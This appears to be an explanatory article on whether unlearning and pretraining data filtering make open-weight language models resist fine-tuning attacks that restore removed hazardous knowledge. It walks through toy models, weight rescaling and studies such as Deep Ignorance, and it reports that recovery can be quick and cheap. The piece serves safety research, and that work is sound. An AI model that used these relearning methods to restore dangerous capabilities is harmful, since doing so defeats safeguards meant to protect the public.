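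*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which builds on gradient routing, tests models with up to five billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened as models grew to that size. After an attack using about half a million tokens, filtered models had recovered less than unlearned ones. The researchers expect partial recovery if the attacker has substantially more data or compute.

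### What the old weights contribute

The usual explanation is that unlearning leaves in place many of the original model's features and circuits for the forgotten subject. Features recognise something in the input, and circuits combine features to produce an answer. An attacker who starts from the old weights only has to reconnect these parts, while one who starts from a fresh model also has to build them. This fits the earlier finding that gradient ascent leaves value vectors almost unchanged.

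A model with two weights shows how large the effect can be. The weight $a$ detects a topic and $b$ turns the detection into an answer, so the output is $ab$. The correct output is 1. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ updates the weights as follows:

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta(1-ab)\,b, \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta(1-ab)\,a$$

Each weight changes in proportion to the other, so a strong detector makes the answer weight grow quickly. In the table, $b$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1. All three models output 0 at first, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers.

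| Where the detector came from | Starting value of $a$ | Steps until the output passes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left over from the original training | 1 | 6 |
| Learned from related, permitted data | 0.5 | 14 |
| Random start | 0.1 | 31 |

The middle row shows why starting from fresh weights doesn't always make relearning slow. A filtered model still learns a lot from permitted text, and some of that knowledge helps with the forbidden subject.

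Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured this kind of help in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They pretrained a three-billion-parameter model without viral proteins, then fine-tuned it to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral proteins. Some of the gain was general skill at the task, since the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. On a separate set of viral tests using proteins unlike those in the fine-tuning data, the filtered model closed only 33% of the gap.

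O'Brien and colleagues may have accidentally produced a similar effect. They tried to strengthen filtering by adding deliberately false biology documents, but this often raised the models' biology scores. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit shortcuts in the test.

Leftover features can't be the whole explanation, because Rosati and colleagues made a filtered model learn faster by rescaling some of its weights, without adding any knowledge.

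Models built from fresh weights eventually relearn if they are trained on enough of the missing data. Every model in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison recovered, and the slowest needed only 0.01% as many tokens as its pretraining used. Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of the lost performance in their protein models. The compute required rose from less than half an exaFLOP (10¹⁸ operations) at 150 million parameters to between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs at three billion. Even so, restoring the largest model cost only $47 to $79.

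It is unclear whether larger models will be harder to restore relative to their original training. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute. The two trends aren't directly comparable because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

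Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the data could be harder. They note that WMDP's datasets and questions, which contain only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

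## Does removing all the information guarantee slow recovery?

Removing all the information from a model doesn't guarantee slow recovery. Training speed depends on how strongly a model's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and two models that know equally little can differ greatly in this. In experiments, models that never had the knowledge have usually learned it more slowly than unlearned models have.

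The common explanation for fast recovery is that the information survived unlearning. Rosati and colleagues challenge the converse, that a model without the information must relearn slowly, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, the paper that defines the loss hitting time. The reasoning they challenge appears in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, a press release about *Deep Ignorance*, in which co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* similarly treats the delay before a model relearns as a measure of how well unlearning worked.

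### Information in the weights and in the activations

Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about $A$, and $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know $B$. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A note that always records the result correctly shares one bit of information with the toss, a note that is right 90% of the time shares 0.53 bits, and a note written without seeing the toss shares none.

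Researchers apply this measure to unlearning in two ways. Information in the weights is how much the finished weights depend on the hazardous dataset, or on the answer to one question, as in Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. It is zero if different hazardous data would have made no predictable difference to the weights. Perfect filtering makes it zero as long as the permitted data is independent of the removed data. The model may still learn a lot about the subject from permitted text, and general knowledge narrows down many answers. For example, anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can rule out that it was founded a million years ago.

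The information in a layer's activations is how much they depend on the correct answers. If it is zero, no probe of any kind can do better than guessing from how common each answer is. This condition is much stricter than the failure of a linear probe, and even a model that never saw the forget data can fail to meet it, as the image classifier retrained without airplanes did. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) reports a similar test in which the missing class could be told apart from the others throughout a retrained network, though less accurately in the last two layers.

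A model's weights can still contain information that is absent from its activations, for example if one layer overwrites the activations on hazardous text while other layers still store the facts.

### Recovery in one step from a model that knows nothing

Suppose $X$ is a feature of a question, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the correct answer $Y$ equals $X$. The model predicts $aX$, where $a$ is a single weight. At $a = 0$ it predicts 0 for every question, so its output contains no information about the answer. Because $X^2 = 1$, the loss on any example is:

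$$\tfrac{1}{2}(aX - Y)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

At $a = 0$ the loss is 0.5 and its slope is −1, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1, where the model answers every question correctly.

The weight needn't contain any information about the hazardous data either. Rosati and colleagues add separate weights for a useful task, train only those weights, using safe data, and leave $a$ at 0. Both kinds of mutual information are then zero and the model is useful, but the attack still takes one step. Mutual information alone therefore can't guarantee that an attack takes more than one step.

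The attack is this fast because the model already has the feature that determines the answer, and one example is enough to connect that feature to the answer. Hazardous knowledge consists of many separate facts, and one example can't supply them all. The toy model therefore shows that removing all the information doesn't always make recovery slow, but it doesn't show that a real model could recover a whole subject this quickly.

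A model that predicts $abX$ shows why the starting weights matter. As in the earlier model with a detector and an answer weight, each weight's update is proportional to the other weight's value. The learning rate is again 1, and the output is for $X = 1$.

| Released weights $(a, b)$ | Output at release | Weights after one step | Steps until the output passes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
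| (0, 0.1) | 0 | (0.1, 0.1) | 4 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | Never |

All three models give the same output and reveal nothing about the answer. They differ in their derivatives, which measure how much the output changes when a weight changes. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $bX$, and with respect to $b$ it is $aX$. At (0, 0) both are zero, so gradient descent can't move either weight. A person with access to the weights could still set $b$ to 0.1 by hand and recover the output in four steps.

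The same problem affects methods that push activations towards a fixed target, as RMU does. A layer might compute $W\phi(x) + v$, where $\phi(x)$ is its input and $W$ and $v$ are its weights. Setting $W$ to zero and $v$ to the target makes the activations equal the target for every input. But the derivatives of the layer's output with respect to $W$ depend only on $\phi(x)$, so they are the same as before unlearning.

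Rosati and colleagues built a version of this on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They froze the model and trained a small network on top of it to sort news articles into four topics. Its activations were $A(sBh)$, where $h$ is the frozen model's activation vector for the article, $A$ and $B$ are matrices, and $s$ is a scaling factor. After training, they set $A$ to zero, which removed all information about the topic from these activations. They then retrained only $A$ and counted the steps until accuracy reached 70%.

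| Scaling factor $s$ | Median steps to 70% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.015 | Over 500 |

The outputs at release were identical for every value of $s$. Training with a factor of $s$ and a learning rate of $\eta$ is equivalent to training with a factor of 1 and a learning rate of $\eta s^2$, so an attacker could remove the delay by raising the learning rate.

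This experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the toy model does. It shows that recovery can be fast when the activations contain no information about the topics. But only $A$ was reset, so the weights of $B$ and the final classifier still contained what they had learned about the topics.

### Full information with slow recovery

Information can also survive completely without speeding up recovery. Suppose a developer trains a single weight, which starts at 0, on one hazardous example whose label is equally likely to be 1 or −1, using a learning rate of 0.5. The developer also trains it on ten safe examples labeled 0, each of which halves the weight.

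The weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5 if the hazardous example comes last, and at about 0.0005 or −0.0005 if it comes first. In both cases the sign reveals the label, so the weight contains the full bit. An attacker who trains on the hazardous example at a learning rate of 0.1 needs 12 steps to bring the loss down to 0.01 if the example came last, and 19 if it came first. Starting from a weight never trained on the example would also take 19 steps.

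Rosati and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Pythia-160M, moving a fixed block of target data to different positions in a longer training run. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. They did not measure mutual information in that experiment, so the results show only that the order of the training data matters.

### Rescaling weights without changing the outputs

SpecDef slows training by using the fact that different weights can define exactly the same function. In attention, for example, the model calculates a query vector and a key vector for each position in the text, and the product of one position's query and another's key determines how much information moves between them. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves every product the same, so the outputs don't change.

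The speed of training does change. Suppose one query weight and one key weight should have a product of 2, but their current product is 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step of gradient descent has these effects:

| | Original weights | Rescaled by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key before the step | 1 and 1 | 8 and 0.125 |
| Product before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Query and key after the step | 1.01 and 1.01 | 8.001 and 0.205 |
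| Product after the step | 1.02 | 1.64 |

The step closes 2% of the gap when it starts from the original weights and 64% when it starts from the rescaled ones. The large query weight gives the key weight a large gradient and magnifies the effect of any change in the key weight on the product.

For plain gradient descent, rescaling by $\alpha$ is equivalent to keeping the original weights and changing their learning rates:

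$$\eta_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{\alpha^2}, \qquad \eta_{\text{key}} = \alpha^2\eta$$

With $\alpha = 8$, the query weights learn 64 times more slowly and the key weights 64 times faster. In the example, an attacker could get a similar result from the original weights by using a learning rate of 0.3, which would raise the product to 1.69 in one step.

Rescaling a model leaves mutual information unchanged, so a guarantee based on that information must set the same minimum number of recovery steps for every rescaled version. That minimum can't exceed the number of steps the fastest version needs to recover.

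Rosati and colleagues used BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to measure how large the difference can be. They trained it to classify news by topic, then used a form of representation scrambling to make it forget two of the four topics. Accuracy on those topics fell from 91.7% to about 53%, close to guessing. One of these unlearned models took 280 steps to recover, but only 25 after they multiplied its query weights by 32 and divided its key weights by 32.

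Rosati and colleagues tried three learning rates for each version and kept the fastest result, so the gap is more convincing than one measured at a single rate. However, the highest rate worked best for both versions, and a still higher one might have helped the original version more. The comparison also covers only one model. They don't claim that the unlearning removed all the information, and they used this case only to show that versions with identical information can recover at very different speeds.

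A comparison with BERT-Tiny models that had skipped the news training makes step counts harder still to interpret. Those models took 75 steps on average, while the unlearned models took 252 without rescaling. The unlearned model therefore looks more resistant than a model that never learned the topics, until someone rescales it, when it looks less resistant. (The models that skipped the training were also much worse on the other two topics, and nobody rescaled them.)

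### Does the choice of optimizer matter?

Most attacks described earlier used AdamW, which partly compensates for differences in gradient size. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) proves that no standard optimizer entirely removes the effect of rescaling if the learning rate stays the same. Rescaling by 8 changes how far each matrix moves, relative to its own size, by a factor of 64 with gradient descent but only about 8 with AdamW.

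Kim divided the query weights of a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model by 8, multiplied its key weights by 8, and trained it for 200 steps with AdamW. Its most likely next token then differed from a balanced version's at 7.3% of positions, compared with 0.65% for the original model. This shows that the models learned differently, but it doesn't show that either learned faster.

Rescaling can also make learning worse. Kim rescaled several kinds of paired matrices in a model with 124 million parameters, most strongly in the later layers. The loss barely changed at first, but after 5,000 more training steps the perplexity was 24.6, compared with 20.8 for the unaltered model.

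The scale of a released model's weights is partly an accident. During ordinary pretraining of Pythia 410M, the query and key matrices in some deep layers came to differ in size by a factor of about 6. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, notes that some common compression methods also rescale weights without changing the model's outputs. Kim also proves that such rescaling can put the parts of a model in any order of gradient size. Gradient size at release is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will relearn, unless researchers first put all the models on a common scale.

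One way to do that is to make the two matrices in each pair equally large. If their sizes are 12 and 3, dividing the first by 2 and multiplying the second by 2 makes both 6. Kim found that after this step, two rescaled copies of the same model trained identically.

### The test on Deep Ignorance

Rosati and colleagues applied rescaling to the strictly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained all the weights on 1,173 biology questions from WMDP and tested the models on another 100. They used plain gradient descent for 293 steps, with four questions per step, and repeated the attack three times with the questions in different orders.

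| Model | Rescaling factor | Training questions | Held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, rescaling the filtered model eliminated its disadvantage. Rescaling the unfiltered model made it slower than the filtered one, although the developers had removed nothing from its training data. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once rescaling is taken into account.

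The results don't fully support that conclusion. On the held-out questions, rescaling closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap, leaving the filtered model 6 points behind. But with only 100 questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is too large to tell whether a real gap remains.

The comparison was also uneven. Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but report no attempt to speed it up. They argue that a guarantee depends on the fastest version of a model, so a fair test would compare the fastest version of each. They also used a single learning rate, which may have suited some versions better than others.

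The attack may have damaged the slowed model instead of just teaching it slowly. The model scored 42.7% on the held-out questions, about ten points below the 52.8% that O'Brien and colleagues measured on the full set before any attack. However, the two tests aren't identical, and the choice of questions could account for a difference of this size.

The choice of questions probably favoured the filtered model too. On the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues had left out of their own test as too easy to guess, the unfiltered model scored 73.3% and the filtered one 49.1%. On the other 868, the scores were 43.2% and 34.7%. The filtered model therefore trailed by more on questions that can be answered with little knowledge of biology, and training on similar questions could teach it how to guess the answers.

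Finally, the attack used test questions, while the much longer one in *Deep Ignorance* used scientific papers. Nobody has reported whether rescaling helps a filtered model learn from papers. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks would probably work better than theirs. As of early December 2026, O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

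In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues more cautiously limit the result to certification, meaning a proof that recovery must be slow. They accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack by changing the starting loss or the way the model learns. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, and it holds even if filtering provides substantial resistance in practice.

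### Is fast recovery still evidence that knowledge survived?

Fast recovery alone is weak evidence that knowledge survived, because a model that knows nothing can also learn quickly. The held-out relearning test gives stronger evidence because it scores the model on facts that the attacker never trains it on. Rescaling might speed up training, but it can't teach the model the birth year of a person unrelated to the training examples.

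The test still requires facts that reveal little about each other. In the $aX$ model, one rule determines the answers for both $X = 1$ and $X = -1$, so training on the first also corrects the second. A held-out test would wrongly suggest that the second answer had survived unlearning.

Measurements taken before an attack can also help predict recovery, even if they can't guarantee it will be slow. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that models whose forgotten knowledge was more accessible before an attack tended to recover more of it. This pattern held within each of the eight unlearning methods tested, so differences between strong and weak methods alone don't explain it. But the measure couldn't predict which facts would return.

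Poor performance at release is a less reliable guide to how slowly a model relearns. Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining and compared two ways of running the optimizer on models with 113 million parameters. The loss on medical papers rose by 10.99 on their scale when ordinary training and gradient ascent shared the optimizer's running averages, and by 0.47 when the averages were separate. Yet the models needed almost the same amount of medical text to relearn, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as a model with filtering alone. Most of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps.

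Their main result also fits poorly with the idea that less information in the weights means slower recovery. Filtering alone keeps the medical documents out of training, while adding gradient ascent makes the weights depend on them. Yet the models trained with both relearned more slowly than those trained with filtering alone. But Glarou and Jaggi did not measure mutual information, so they can't say how much the weights revealed about the documents.
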